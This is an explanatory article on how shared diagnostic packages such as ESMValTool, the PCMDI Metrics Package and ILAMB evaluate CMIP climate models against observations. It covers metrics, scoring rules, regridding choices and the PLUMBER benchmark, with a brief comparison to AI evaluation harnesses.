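# Community diagnostic packages for climate models, and how they compare with open-source AI evaluation harnesses

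## Why climate models came to be tested with shared tools

Community diagnostic packages are open-source programs that groups of climate scientists write to compare the output of many climate models with observations, using the same calculations for each model. Two common ones are ESMValTool and the PCMDI Metrics Package. A newer system, the Rapid Evaluation Framework (REF), runs these and two other packages on simulations as the world's modelling centres publish them. The closest equivalent in AI is the evaluation harness, which gives an AI model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers.

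The climate packages test Earth system models, which are computer simulations of the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land. Each model divides the globe into a grid of boxes and moves forward in short steps of simulated time. At each step, it uses the laws of motion and thermodynamics to calculate how air, water and heat pass between the boxes. A growing number of models now have atmospheric boxes close to 25 to 50 kilometres across (Beadling, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *Observational Data for Next-Generation Climate Model Evaluation*). A single cloud is smaller than that, so models use approximate formulas to represent clouds. Scientists adjust the constants in such formulas until the simulated climate looks right, a process they call tuning.

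*Systematic Benchmarking of Climate Models* (Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) separates "physical" climate models, which go back to the late 1960s, from Earth system models, which add processes such as atmospheric chemistry and the exchange of carbon between air, land and sea. Both count as climate models, and the shared packages test both. Modelling centres, such as the Met Office in Britain, build and run these models and are the counterparts of AI developers.

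### What CMIP asks of the centres

Since 1995, climate modelling centres have run the same experiments and published the output through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), part of the World Climate Research Programme. The first round had 21 models and one experiment. Hassler and colleagues now count more than 100 models, hundreds of experiments and over 15 petabytes of public data. The seventh phase, CMIP7, is under way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the results in its reports, which governments draw on for climate policy, so the quality of the models matters to people far outside the centres.

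To take part in CMIP, a centre must complete a small set of compulsory experiments and publish the results in CMIP's data format. *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design* (Eyring, Bony and colleagues, 2016) called these requirements the "entry cards". Most of the experiments belong to the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for climate). *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the compulsory set for the current phase. All other experiments are voluntary, including the Assessment Fast Track, a selection meant to serve the next IPCC report.

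Several of the compulsory experiments are deliberately unrealistic. In the control run, greenhouse gases stay at their 1850 level for centuries. Two more runs branch off from it to show how the model responds to added carbon dioxide. In one, the concentration jumps to four times its pre-industrial level, and in the other it rises by 1 per cent a year. Researchers can compare how different models respond to quadrupled carbon dioxide, but they can't check those responses against measurements because none exist for such conditions.

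The historical simulation is the one that researchers can fairly compare with observations, because its inputs follow what happened. It starts in 1850 and, in CMIP7, ends in 2021. Throughout, the centre gives the model the best available data on the influences on the real climate, which climate scientists call forcings: greenhouse gases, the sun's output, volcanic eruptions, airborne particles from human activity, and changes in land use. CMIP supplies these as common datasets because, as Hassler and colleagues note, even small differences in forcing can change a simulation considerably.

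Two kinds of run complicate the comparison with observations. The first is AMIP, an atmosphere-only run in the DECK. It also allows comparison, but it tests only part of the model because the centre prescribes the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. Beadling and colleagues point out that such runs are sometimes closer to the observed climate simply because of these prescribed conditions. The second is a variant of the historical simulation in which the model receives carbon dioxide emissions and calculates the concentration itself. Dunne and colleagues report that by 2014 the concentrations in the CMIP6 models that ran it ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high. A model with the wrong concentration may get the temperature wrong even if its treatment of heat and radiation is sound.

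### Why the weather need not match

A historical simulation of 1998 will not reproduce that year's actual weather, nor is it expected to. Unlike a weather forecast, which starts from today's measurements, it starts from some point in the control run, with its own arrangement of winds and currents. The climate system is chaotic, so small differences at the start grow until they have changed every storm. The timing of slower natural swings differs too. El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall across much of the world, will arrive in different years in the model and in reality. Beadling and colleagues describe the observed record itself as one of many that a chaotic system could have produced.

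A climate model should match the statistics of the observed climate: the average over several decades, the size of the variations around it, the seasonal cycle, and how often extremes occur. Thirty years is a usual period, but whether that is long enough depends on the quantity, and for regional rainfall it often isn't.

Jain, Scaife and colleagues (2023), in *Importance of internal variability for climate model assessment*, show how easily chance can pass for error. Even a perfect model with perfect inputs, compared with perfect observations, can disagree with them through chaotic variability alone. Their main case is the Indian summer monsoon. Observations show rainfall declining over parts of India in the second half of the twentieth century, while most models show it increasing, and researchers have blamed the mismatch on particles in the air, on land use and on the warming of the Indian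 Ocean. Jain and colleagues took a set of model simulations, removed the average trend, and drew from them 10,000 artificial rainfall series of 51 years each. Any trend that remained in a series was the work of chance. They put the odds of a drying trend stronger than the strongest on record at about 1 in 18, and the odds of a wetting trend stronger than the strongest on record at about 1 in 160. One in 18 is uncommon, but it is a weak basis for declaring the models wrong. (The estimate of chance does come from models, though only from those whose rainfall statistics the team could not tell apart from the observed ones.)

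Extremes are even harder to evaluate. In July 2021, parts of Germany received as much as 150 millimetres of rain in a day. Jain and colleagues searched several models for a comparable day anywhere in Europe and found several such days, some of them wetter. Anyone who searches a simulation only for that flood in that place will probably not find it, and may conclude that the model cannot produce such rain.

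Climate modellers run the same model many times from slightly different starting points to measure how much the results vary by chance. CMIP7 strongly encourages this for the historical simulation but requires only one run. A test of a single run measures the combined effects of the model and chance, whatever software is used.

### The archive, the file format and the observations

A program that applies one test to a hundred models has to find each model's output, read it, and have reference data to compare it with. Each of these required its own shared infrastructure.

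The Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF) archives CMIP output in linked data centres, called nodes, from which anyone can download it.

The second piece is a common way of writing files. The Climate and Forecast (CF) conventions set out the metadata a file should include: the physical quantity and its standard name, the units, and the places and times covered. For example, one file may give rainfall in millimetres per day and another in kilograms per square metre per second, so the numbers for the same rainfall differ by a factor of 86,400. A person would notice the difference, but a program working through thousands of files needs reliable labels. CMIP adds stricter rules, including a fixed vocabulary of names, and many centres meet them by using the Climate Model Output Rewriter (CMOR) to put a model's raw output into the required form.

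The third is obs4MIPs (Observations for Model Intercomparison Projects). It formats satellite products and other measurements with CMOR and publishes them on ESGF alongside the simulations, so the same few lines of code can open both observed and simulated rainfall. A reference dataset is one used as the standard in a comparison. The term covers raw measurements, products that fill the gaps between measurements, and reanalyses, which combine past observations with a weather model.

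The collection has large gaps. Beadling and colleagues write that most of it consists of global fields for the atmosphere or the sea surface, as monthly averages on a grid of about 100 kilometres. It has little data from individual weather stations, from below the ocean's surface, or at the daily or hourly resolution needed to study floods. They also describe a feedback loop in which analysts prefer datasets that are already in the right format and cite them more, which makes the next analyst more likely to choose them.

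Observed and modelled variables with the same name may also mean different things. Satellites measure radiation, and scientists infer rainfall from it using further assumptions, whereas a model calculates rainfall directly. For clouds, researchers have written "satellite simulators", which calculate what an instrument would have measured over the simulated atmosphere, and they compare the results with real readings.

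### Diagnostic, metric and score

The definitions of diagnostic, metric and score used here follow *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track* (Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues, 2026). A diagnostic is a defined comparison of model output with a reference dataset, or of several models with one another. A metric is a single statistic within a diagnostic. A score is a number from 0 to 1 obtained by transforming one metric or combining several.

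In an invented example, a region has four grid boxes of equal area. Observed rainfall over thirty years averages 2, 4, 6 and 8 millimetres a day in the four boxes, and a model gives 3, 3, 7 and 7. The comparison of the two maps is the diagnostic. One metric in it is the bias, the average of the errors. The errors are +1, −1, +1 and −1, so the bias is zero. Another is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which is 1 millimetre a day. A diagnostic usually contains more than one metric because each can miss errors that another detects, as the bias does here. For rainfall it might also include the correlation between the two maps and the timing of the wet season.

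Turning an error of 1 millimetre into a score requires deciding how bad that error is. One rule divides the error by the average observed rainfall, 5 millimetres, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives the model a score of 0.8. Another rule divides instead by the standard deviation of the observed values, about 2.2 millimetres, which gives the same model 0.55. Both rules are defensible. A score is easier to read than a metric and easier to compare with scores for temperature or sea ice, but unlike the metric, it depends on which rule is chosen.

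Terms vary across the field. In a 2008 paper cited by Hassler and colleagues, Peter Gleckler and others use "metric" for any single number that measures the distance between a model and a reference, and "diagnostic" for the much wider range of maps, plots and analyses that a scientist may judge by eye.

### From in-house evaluation to shared packages

Modelling centres have always tested their own models. They evaluate a model during development, then publish a description of its performance once the model is final and the main simulations are complete. Hoffman and colleagues identify three problems with relying on these evaluations alone.

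Evaluation results often come too late for assessment reports. They are also scattered across technical reports and journals, some behind a paywall, and only some reach the IPCC, so a reader who wants to know how well thirty models simulate rainfall has to piece the answer together. Modelling centres also use different methods. If one centre measures its model's rainfall error against a satellite product for one period, and another uses a different product and different years, the two figures cannot be used to rank the models or even to show that they differ.

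Hoffman and colleagues built the REF, so in listing these faults they are also making the case for their own system. But they do not accuse the centres of flattering their models, and all three faults would remain even if every centre reported with complete honesty.

The move away from in-house testing took about two decades. CMIP supplied comparable simulations from 1995. In 2008 Gleckler and others introduced the portrait diagram, a grid of coloured squares that shows each model's error for each variable relative to the median model. The diagram fits a whole generation of models on one page. Papers describing the PCMDI Metrics Package and ESMValTool appeared in 2016, and one on ILAMB, a package for the land surface and its carbon cycle, followed in 2018.

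By then, researchers wanted to run shared code routinely as well as exchange it. As Hassler and colleagues recount, Veronika Eyring and others argued in 2016 that CMIP had become too large for each group to evaluate models in its own way. They wanted the community to pool its diagnostic code and observations and run the code on the ESGF's own computers. A second paper, in 2019, described the full plan, in which packages would test new simulations automatically soon after the centres published them.

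That vision came only partly true for CMIP6. The packages improved greatly and contributed more to the IPCC's report than before, but the automatic testing did not work as planned. Every centre had agreed to use the prescribed file format, but not all of them managed to keep to it. Deviations that a human analyst would have thought trivial made the programs fail because no one was there to correct them.

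## How the packages calculate metrics and scores

The archive stores a historical simulation as a long series of maps. On a one-degree grid, each map has 64,800 boxes, so 25 years of monthly rainfall contain more than 19 million values. A package has to reduce these to a single number in a table, and choices at several steps can change that number.

Some of these choices are different in the PCMDI Metrics Package (PMP) and ILAMB (International Land Model Benchmarking). PMP comes from the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison, a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that has helped design model comparison projects since 1989. *Systematic and objective evaluation of Earth system models* (Lee, Gleckler and colleagues, 2024) describes the third version of PMP, which calculates well-established statistics for the physical climate and publishes them as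 metrics. ILAMB, the land package, calculates metrics and also converts them into scores. Collier, Hoffman and colleagues built it to compare models with ground measurements, satellite products and reanalyses (*The International Land Model Benchmarking (ILAMB) System*, 2018).

### One grid for two maps

A program calculates a model's rainfall error by subtracting the observed map from the model's map, box by box. The boxes rarely line up, so the program first puts both maps on the same grid, which is called regridding. For its standard comparison of average climates, PMP averages each season over the years 1981 to 2005 and interpolates the model and the observations to boxes 2.5 degrees wide. This produces four seasonal maps of 10,368 boxes each. At the equator, each box is about 280 kilometres across, which is too coarse to show a mountain valley.

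The order of regridding and calculation makes little difference to seasonal averages but can matter a great deal for extremes. Suppose one grid box receives 80 millimetres of rain on Monday and none on Tuesday, while its neighbour receives none on Monday and 80 on Tuesday. A program that finds the wettest day in each box and then merges the boxes reports 80 millimetres. A program that merges the boxes first reports 40, because the two boxes average 40 on each day. According to Lee and colleagues, Michael Wehner and others noted in 2021 that this order affects how well models reproduce observed extremes. PMP's developers also plan to add a stricter form of regridding that conserves totals, so that a region's total rainfall stays the same when the grid changes.

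ILAMB avoids interpolation error by dividing the grid boxes into smaller ones. *Scoring Methods in the ILAMB Benchmarking Package*, a 2018 talk by Collier, Hoffman and colleagues, explained the method, which keeps every box edge from both grids. If one grid has edges at 0, 2, 4 and 6 degrees and the other at 0, 3 and 6, the combined grid has edges at 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each new box lies inside one box of each original grid, so it can keep both values unchanged.

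Coastlines also complicate comparisons, because two datasets may differ on which areas are land. ILAMB reports the model's average separately for the area that both datasets cover and for the area that only the model covers. In a table of ILAMB results hosted by NERSC, a supercomputing centre of the US Department of Energy, the model bcc-csm1-1 averages 1.42 millimetres of water a day over all its land, but 1.25 where the reference dataset also has values. If the first figure were compared with the reference average, part of the apparent error would come only from the difference in area.

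### The root mean square error and the portrait plot

Once both maps share a grid, the root mean square error is

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(m_i - o_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i}}$$

where *m* is the model's value in box *i*, *o* is the observed value and *w* is the area of the box. The area matters because boxes on a grid of latitude and longitude become narrower towards the poles, and one at 60 degrees north has half the area of one at the equator. Take an error of 1 at the equator and an error of 3 at 60 degrees north. Without the weights, the root mean square error of the two boxes is about 2.24. With them it is about 1.91, because the larger error covers less of the planet.

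An error of 1.5 millimetres a day for rainfall can't share a colour scale with an error of 2 degrees for temperature. Gleckler and others solved this in their portrait diagram by expressing each error relative to the median model:

$$E_{\text{rel}} = \frac{E - E_{\text{median}}}{E_{\text{median}}}$$

If five models have rainfall errors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, the median is 1.0 and the relative errors are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.5. A value of 0.2 means the model's error is 20 per cent larger than the median, whatever the variable. The median is a safer reference than the mean because one very bad model barely changes it.

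PMP's developers call the diagram a portrait plot. They give each model a row and divide each square into four triangles, one per season, coloured by relative error. A reader can look along a row to find that model's weak points. Lee and colleagues note that neighbouring rows often look alike when the models come from the same centre, which suggests that successive or sibling models have similar errors.

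The colours show only how a model compares with the others in the plot. If every centre halved its rainfall error, the median would also halve and the rainfall squares would stay the same colour. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate one median from the CMIP5 and CMIP6 models together, so that an improvement between the two generations changes the colours from one panel to the next. They also show the errors at their actual size in a parallel coordinate plot, which has a vertical axis for each variable.

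PMP calculates these statistics for the whole globe, the tropics, and the middle and high latitudes of each hemisphere, with land and ocean combined or separately. Because observations also contain errors, it repeats the calculation with alternative reference datasets where they exist.

### The Taylor diagram

A large root mean square error may come from a model that is too wet everywhere, one that puts the rain in the wrong places, or one that exaggerates the contrast between wet and dry regions. The Taylor diagram, which Karl Taylor introduced in 2001, helps to tell the last two apart. It leaves out the overall bias by subtracting each map's own average first. What remains is the centred root mean square error, and it depends on three quantities:

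$$E_c^2 = \sigma_m^2 + \sigma_o^2 - 2\,\sigma_m\,\sigma_o\,R$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model map (*m*) or the observed map (*o*), a measure of how much the map's values vary from place to place. *R* is the correlation between the two maps. If the model's standard deviation is 5, the observed one is 4 and the correlation is 0.9, the right-hand side is 25 + 16 − 36 = 5, so the centred error is √5, or about 2.24.

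The equation has the same form as the law of cosines, which relates the three sides of a triangle to one of its angles, so a single point on a plot can show all three statistics. The point's distance from the origin is the model's standard deviation, and its angle from the horizontal axis represents the correlation (about 26 degrees for a correlation of 0.9). The observations have their own point on the horizontal axis, and the distance between the two points is the centred error.

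The square of the full error is the square of the bias plus the square of the centred error. If the model in the example were also 2 units too high on average, its full error would be √(4 + 5) = 3, but the Taylor diagram would not change.

The same equation shows a weakness of the root mean square error. Suppose the observed standard deviation is 4 and a model's correlation with observations is 0.5. If the model's standard deviation is also 4, its centred error is 4. If its contrasts were half as strong, with a standard deviation of 2, the error would fall to about 3.46. A model that puts features in the wrong place can therefore have a lower error if those features are fainter, even though the map is no better. The diagram shows the loss of contrast as well as the error.

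Lee and colleagues use the diagram to compare two versions of a model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. For each variable, an arrow runs from the older version to the newer. The arrows for the heat trapped by clouds point towards the observations in every season. The two versions are nearly identical for the net radiation at the top of the atmosphere, except in the northern winter.

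### Comparing patterns of variability

Maps of averages do not show how the climate fluctuates. Much of this variation occurs in recurring patterns called modes. In the North Atlantic Oscillation, for example, air pressure near Iceland tends to be low when pressure near the Azores is high, and vice versa. A simulation is not expected to reproduce the timing of these swings, so a test can assess only their shape and strength.

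The traditional method finds the pattern that accounts for the largest share of the variation, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. Statisticians call these patterns empirical orthogonal functions. An analyst can extract them from the observations and from the model and compare the first pattern from each. This comparison can mislead when the patterns rank differently in the two. A model may simulate the North Atlantic Oscillation well but make another pattern slightly stronger, so the oscillation ranks second. The analyst then compares two unrelated patterns and wrongly concludes that the model simulates the oscillation poorly.

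By default, PMP extracts the pattern from the observations alone and measures how strongly it appears in the model. At each time step, it multiplies the model's departure from its own average at each place by the observed pattern's value there, then adds up the products. In a simplified example with two places, the observed pattern is +1 at the Azores and −1 at Iceland. If the simulated pressure in one month is 3 units above average at the Azores and 5 below at Iceland, the sum is 3 + 5 = 8. A month with −2 at the Azores and +4 at Iceland gives −6. The monthly sums form a series that tracks the rise and fall of the pattern. PMP divides the standard deviation of this series by that of the matching observed series, so a ratio of 1.25 means the model's swings are 25% larger than observed.

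PMP's developers call this approach the common basis function method. It projects a simulation onto the observed pattern and measures how the model varies along that pattern. The projection gives a result even when the model's own strongest pattern is different, so an analyst who wants to know how the model varies most strongly also has to look at the model's own patterns.

PMP's test of the Madden–Julian Oscillation calls for similar caution. The oscillation is a zone of tropical storms that travels eastwards over 30 to 60 days. PMP divides the strength of eastward-moving rainfall in that band of periods by the strength of westward-moving rainfall. The observed ratio is about 2.49. Lee and colleagues warn that the band fits the observed oscillation, but a model's oscillation may travel at a different speed.

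To measure monsoon timing, PMP adds up the average rainfall through the year in five-day steps and divides the running total by the annual total. In most regions, the monsoon begins when this fraction passes 20 per cent and ends when it passes 80 per cent. Dividing by the annual total removes the model's overall wet or dry bias, so a model with half the observed rain can still get a perfect result for timing.

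### What PMP has found across generations of models

PMP's online archive has statistics for all the historical and AMIP simulations that centres have contributed to CMIP. A centre with a new version of its model can run PMP on it and compare the results with those in the archive, without downloading the output of a hundred other models. The largest analysis that Lee and colleagues describe is a 2021 study by Lee and others of modes of variability outside the tropics, which covered about 130 models from CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6, with some 850 historical simulations and some 300 AMIP runs.

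CMIP6 models are better than CMIP5 models in many respects, but not all. For most of the variables in the comparison of average climates, the typical CMIP6 model has a smaller error than the typical CMIP5 model. CMIP6 models also do better on several measures of El Niño, especially the seasonal cycle of the tropical Pacific and the effects on distant weather. Outside the tropics, they simulate the shapes of the modes of variability better for most modes and seasons, though it isn't clear that they simulate the strength better. For extreme daily rainfall, Wehner and others found no meaningful difference between CMIP5 and CMIP6, and finer grids did little to improve three-hour extremes. A spurious second band of heavy tropical rain has persisted across CMIP phases.

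Chance variation between runs of a single model can be larger than the differences a reader might want to interpret. CESM2, a model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, has an average ratio of 2.47 on the test of eastward-moving rainfall, almost exactly the observed value, but its individual runs range from 1.87 to 3.23. If the centre had published only one run, the model's ratio could have appeared too low or too high.

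PMP also evaluates cloud feedback, the way clouds change as the world warms and so add to or reduce the warming. This feedback is the main reason models disagree about how much warming carbon dioxide causes. No measurement of it can serve as a reference map, so the package uses values that a group of experts derived from theory, observations and detailed models. PMP calculates six components of the feedback by comparing an ordinary AMIP run with one in which the sea surface is 4 degrees warmer. Mark Zelinka and others then examined whether models with realistic present-day clouds also have realistic feedback, and found only a loose link. Models with smaller errors in today's clouds tend to have stronger feedback, which is not necessarily more accurate. But no model with poor present-day clouds matched the experts' values well, so good results for today's climate seem to be necessary for realistic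 feedback, though they don't guarantee it.

### How ILAMB turns an error into a score

PMP produces hundreds of statistics for each simulation and leaves the user to weigh them, whereas ILAMB combines its results into overall scores. By 2018, ILAMB compared models with 63 datasets for 25 variables and showed the overall scores in a coloured table on its front page.

The conversion from error to score uses an exponential function:

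$$S = e^{-\alpha\varepsilon}$$

The Greek letter ε stands for the relative error, and α is a constant that sets how quickly the score falls as the error grows. Setting α to about 0.69, for example, would give a relative error of 1 a score of 0.5. For the bias and the root mean square error, Collier and colleagues left α at 1. An error of zero then scores 1, and larger errors score closer to zero without reaching it. A relative error of 0.5 scores 0.61, an error of 1 scores 0.37 and an error of 2 scores 0.14.

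ILAMB calculates the relative error at each place by dividing the error by the standard deviation of the observations over time, which measures how much the observed quantity normally varies there. For the bias, the error is the absolute difference between the model's average and the observed average. For the root mean square error, ILAMB first subtracts the average from each series, so that a constant bias doesn't count against the model twice.

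ILAMB then averages the scores for each place on the map over the globe. For quantities that represent a mass, such as carbon or water, the 2018 method weights each place by the observed amount, so a rainforest that takes up a lot of carbon counts for more than a desert of the same size.

Three more scores complete the set. The score for phase compares the timing of the seasonal cycle and falls from 1 when the model's peak comes at the right time of year to 0 when it comes six months out. Another score measures whether the quantity varies from year to year by the right amount. The score for spatial distribution uses two ingredients of the Taylor diagram, the correlation *R* and the ratio σ of the model's standard deviation to the observed one:

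$$S_{\text{dist}} = \frac{2(1+R)}{(\sigma + 1/\sigma)^2}$$

The earlier values of 5, 4 and 0.9 give a ratio of 1.25 and a score of about 0.90. A model with exactly the right pattern and contrast would score 1.

### Why the weights can decide the winner

The overall score for a variable is an average of the five, but the root mean square error counts twice. amber, a package for the programming language R that follows the 2018 ILAMB paper, gives the formula as

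$$S_{\text{overall}} = \frac{S_{\text{bias}} + 2S_{\text{rmse}} + S_{\text{phase}} + S_{\text{iav}} + S_{\text{dist}}}{6}$$

where iav is short for interannual variability. Published results agree with it. In the table hosted by NERSC, bcc-csm1-1 has scores of 0.374 for bias, 0.269 for root mean square error, 0.713 for phase, 0.457 for interannual variability and 0.758 for spatial distribution. A plain average of these would be 0.514. The overall score in the table is 0.473, which is what the formula gives when the error counts twice.

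The extra weight lowers that model's score by four hundredths. In other cases it changes which of two models comes out ahead, as in this invented example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Root mean square error | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Phase | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Interannual variability | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Spatial distribution | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Plain average | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Average with the error counted twice | 0.717 | 0.733 |

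Model A has the smaller bias and the better seasonal timing, while Model B has the smaller root mean square error. A ranks higher overall if that error counts once, but B ranks higher if its weight exceeds 1.67, as it does when the error counts twice. According to amber, the double weight emphasises the importance of the error, which is a judgement and not something physics determines. ILAMB publishes the five scores beside the total, so users can see the effect of the weight, but a report that copies only the total loses that information.

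### A scoring rule that favoured the tropics

ILAMB's developers later found a fault in their own method. In *Methodological Developments in the International Land Model Benchmarking (ILAMB) Effort*, Collier, Hoffman and Lawrence showed that, for many datasets, a model's global score closely followed its score in the tropics. They traced this to the decisions to divide the error by local variability and to weight by mass.

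To use invented numbers, suppose a model's estimate of photosynthesis is off by 1 gram of carbon per square metre per day in two forests. The tropical forest is green all year, so its observed standard deviation is only 0.5. The northern forest stops photosynthesizing in winter, so its standard deviation is 3. Dividing the error by the standard deviation gives relative errors of 2 and 0.33, so the model scores 0.14 in the tropics and 0.72 in the north. Mass weighting then gives the tropical score more influence on the global average, because more carbon passes through that forest.

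Collier, Hoffman and Lawrence (2023), in *Scoring Changes in the ILAMB Methodology*, proposed a replacement. They divide the land into biomes, regions with similar vegetation and climate, where errors ought to be of similar size. In each biome, they collect the absolute biases of a set of models and find the value that 98 per cent of them stay below. The new score at each place is

$$S = 1 - \frac{|b|}{b_{98}}$$

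where *b* is the bias of the model under test and *b*₉₈ is that threshold. If the result is negative, the score is zero. The global score is then a plain average over area, without the mass weighting. Under the old rule, a large error in CESM2's photosynthesis at high latitudes was hard to see on the map of scores, though few other models shared it. Under the new one it stands out.

The change removes one problem, but a model's score no longer depends only on that model and the observations. *Methodological Developments in the International Land Model Benchmarking Effort* (Collier, Hoffman and Lawrence, 2024) explains that the scoring thresholds now come from a selection of CMIP5 and CMIP6 models. If all of them simulate a biome badly, its threshold is high, so a poor result there can earn a good score. The score also depends on the percentile used to set the threshold. A bias of 1 scores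 0.75 if the threshold is 4, but 0.33 if a lower percentile reduces the threshold to 1.5.

Both rules remain in use. The documentation of ILAMB's current software lists the 2018 method as the default for bias and the regional method as an option, with the 70th percentile as its standard threshold. Mass weighting is off by default. Two ILAMB scores for the same model can therefore differ because of the settings, so readers need to know the settings before comparing scores.

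The ILAMB code can also test ocean models when a user gives it different reference data. This configuration, called International Ocean Model Benchmarking (IOMB), focuses on the chemistry and biology of the upper ocean. The ILAMB project released it in June 2023 (ILAMB, 2023, *Release of the International Ocean Model Benchmarking (IOMB) configuration*).

### Better than the others, or good enough?

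Hassler and colleagues reject using a table of overall scores to pick the best model. They see benchmarking as a way to give users consistent information, and think a model's suitability depends on the region, the variable and the question. Lee and colleagues take a similar view of PMP and leave any ranking or weighting to the people who use the results. A planner concerned with drought in the Sahel may have good reason to prefer a model with a mediocre global score.

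Even a perfect ranking would not show whether any of the models is good enough. The relative error in a portrait plot can't show this, because half the models always have errors at or below the median. The meaning of an ILAMB score of 0.6 depends on the formula, although the score looks absolute. Both measures lack a level of performance that a model ought to reach, set before anyone sees the results.

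*The plumbing of land surface models* (Best et al., 2015) set such a level in an experiment called PLUMBER. It tested 13 land surface models, the parts of climate models that calculate what happens to sunlight and water at the ground. The land gives off most of the energy it absorbs from the sun by warming the air (sensible heat) and evaporating water (latent heat). Instruments on towers at 20 sites around the world had recorded both, along with the weather. The researchers gave each model the recorded weather and compared the heat flows it calculated with the measured ones.

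The researchers also ran several much simpler methods on the same weather data. Two were old physical formulas, and the others were statistical fits with no physics. The simplest fit was a straight-line relationship between incoming sunlight and the heat flow. The most elaborate used sunlight, air temperature and humidity, sorted the conditions into groups and fitted a separate line to each group. The researchers tested each fit at a site whose data they had not used to make it.

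All the land models beat the old physical formulas. For sensible heat, however, the straight-line fit that used only sunlight beat every model on average, and the fit with three inputs beat them all for both sensible and latent heat. If the researchers had only ranked the 13 models against each other, they would have found a best one and might well have judged it good enough.

The result reflects badly on the land models because they had more information than the regressions. They received the same sunlight, temperature and humidity, as well as rainfall and wind, and they track soil moisture, while the regressions didn't account for earlier rain. This doesn't mean a regression should replace the land component of a climate model, because a statistical fit to today's conditions may fail in the warmer climate with more carbon dioxide that climate models have to simulate. But this doesn't explain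 why the land models did worse under today's conditions, with the weather supplied.

One possible explanation was error in the measurements. The energy flows recorded at such towers often don't add up, and a regression can learn to reproduce the imbalance, while a land model can't because it has to conserve energy. Researchers tested this explanation in a follow-up analysis and rejected it. They also checked whether a few sites or particular metrics had skewed the result, and found the method sound. The models calculated the total available energy reasonably well but divided it poorly between warming the air and evaporating water, a fault they seemed to share. A later re-analysis found more variety among the models than the original averages had suggested, but still could not explain why simple regressions did so much better. Researchers have since run a second experiment, PLUMBER2, designed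 to keep the conclusions from depending on a single metric, dataset, place or period.

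## How ESMValTool turns an archive into a result

The choice of grid, years, reference dataset and order of calculations can change a model's measured error. Users of ESMValTool (the Earth System Model Evaluation Tool) record these choices in a recipe, a text file that lists the data, the steps that prepare them and the scripts that analyse them. Another scientist who has the recipe and the data can see where a map came from and run the same analysis.

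The software consists of two packages. ESMValCore finds and prepares the data, and ESMValTool contains the recipes and the diagnostic scripts, which do the scientific analysis and draw the figures. The current version is 2.15.0, from 28 July 2026, according to ecosyste.ms' *ESMValTool*, a page of statistics about the project's public code. Version 2.14.0 came out in March.

### A recipe for three temperature maps

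Suppose a scientist wants to know where three CMIP6 models are too warm or too cold. The main part of the recipe could look like this:

```yaml
datasets:
  - {dataset: BCC-ESM1, project: CMIP6, exp: historical, ensemble: r1i1p1f1, grid: gn}
  - {dataset: NorESM2-LM, project: CMIP6, exp: historical, ensemble: r1i1p1f1, grid: gn}
  - {dataset: EC-Earth3, project: CMIP6, exp: historical, ensemble: r1i1p1f1, grid: gr}
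  - {dataset: ERA5, project: native6, type: reanaly, version: v1, tier: 3}

preprocessors:
  average_map:
    regrid:
      target_grid: 2x2
      scheme: linear
    climate_statistics:
      operator: mean

diagnostics:
  temperature_bias:
    variables:
      tas:
        mip: Amon
        start_year: 1985
        end_year: 2014
        preprocessor: average_map
    scripts:
      draw_maps:
        script: bias_maps.py
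```

The datasets block lists the three models and ERA5, a reanalysis that serves as the reference dataset. Each model's line gives the CMIP phase, the experiment, the run and the grid. The preprocessors block defines a chain of steps, which the scientist has named `average_map`. These steps put each dataset on a 2-degree grid and then average it over time.

The diagnostics block applies that chain to one variable, `tas`, CMIP's short name for near-surface air temperature. `Amon` selects monthly averages for the atmosphere. The last line points to a script that subtracts the ERA5 map from each model's map and plots the three results. A complete recipe also has a documentation block with a title, authors and scientific references.

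A critic who thinks 1985 to 2014 is the wrong period can change two numbers in the recipe and run it again. Adding a fourth model takes one more line in the recipe.

### How ESMValCore prepares the data

The user starts the run with a single command. ESMValCore works out which files it needs and looks for them in the folders listed in the user's configuration file. It can also download CMIP output from ESGF. Reference data can take more effort because ESMValTool comes without observations. Its developers recommend obs4MIPs where possible, and for other products they supply scripts that convert the original files to the CMIP format. In *Earth System Model Evaluation Tool (ESMValTool) v2.0*, Righi, Andela and colleagues (2020) counted 46 observational and reanalysis datasets with such a script. Some of these datasets are available only to registered users or on request.

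ESMValCore then checks each file against CMIP's format rules, including the names and order of the coordinates, the units and the marking of missing values. Deviations from these rules prevented automatic testing in CMIP6. The package corrects known faults with fixes, which are short pieces of code that apply only to a particular model, variable or CMIP phase. A fix might rename a coordinate or correct a unit.

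The fixes save users from each having to discover the same fault, and anyone can inspect the code. But the results are based on the repaired output, which may differ from what the centre published. This hardly matters for a misspelt coordinate, but if a fix changes the data values, the model's measured error depends on whether the programmer correctly understood what the centre meant.

Some variables need a calculation before they can be compared. For example, satellite products usually give the total ozone in a column of air, while CMIP5 models provide ozone at each height. ESMValCore can add up the model's values to get the total. In 2020 it could derive 34 variables this way.

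ESMValCore then regrids the data. On a 2-degree grid, each map has 16,200 boxes, whatever the model's own resolution. The recipe sets the regridding method, which matters most where the data have gaps. Linear interpolation estimates each new value from the old values around it, and ESMValCore leaves the new box empty if any of those are missing. With data that cover only land, a small island can disappear because every new box over it has some sea nearby. The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the closest old value, roughly preserves the coastline. Righi and colleagues warn that no method suits every problem and that regridding can introduce systematic errors.

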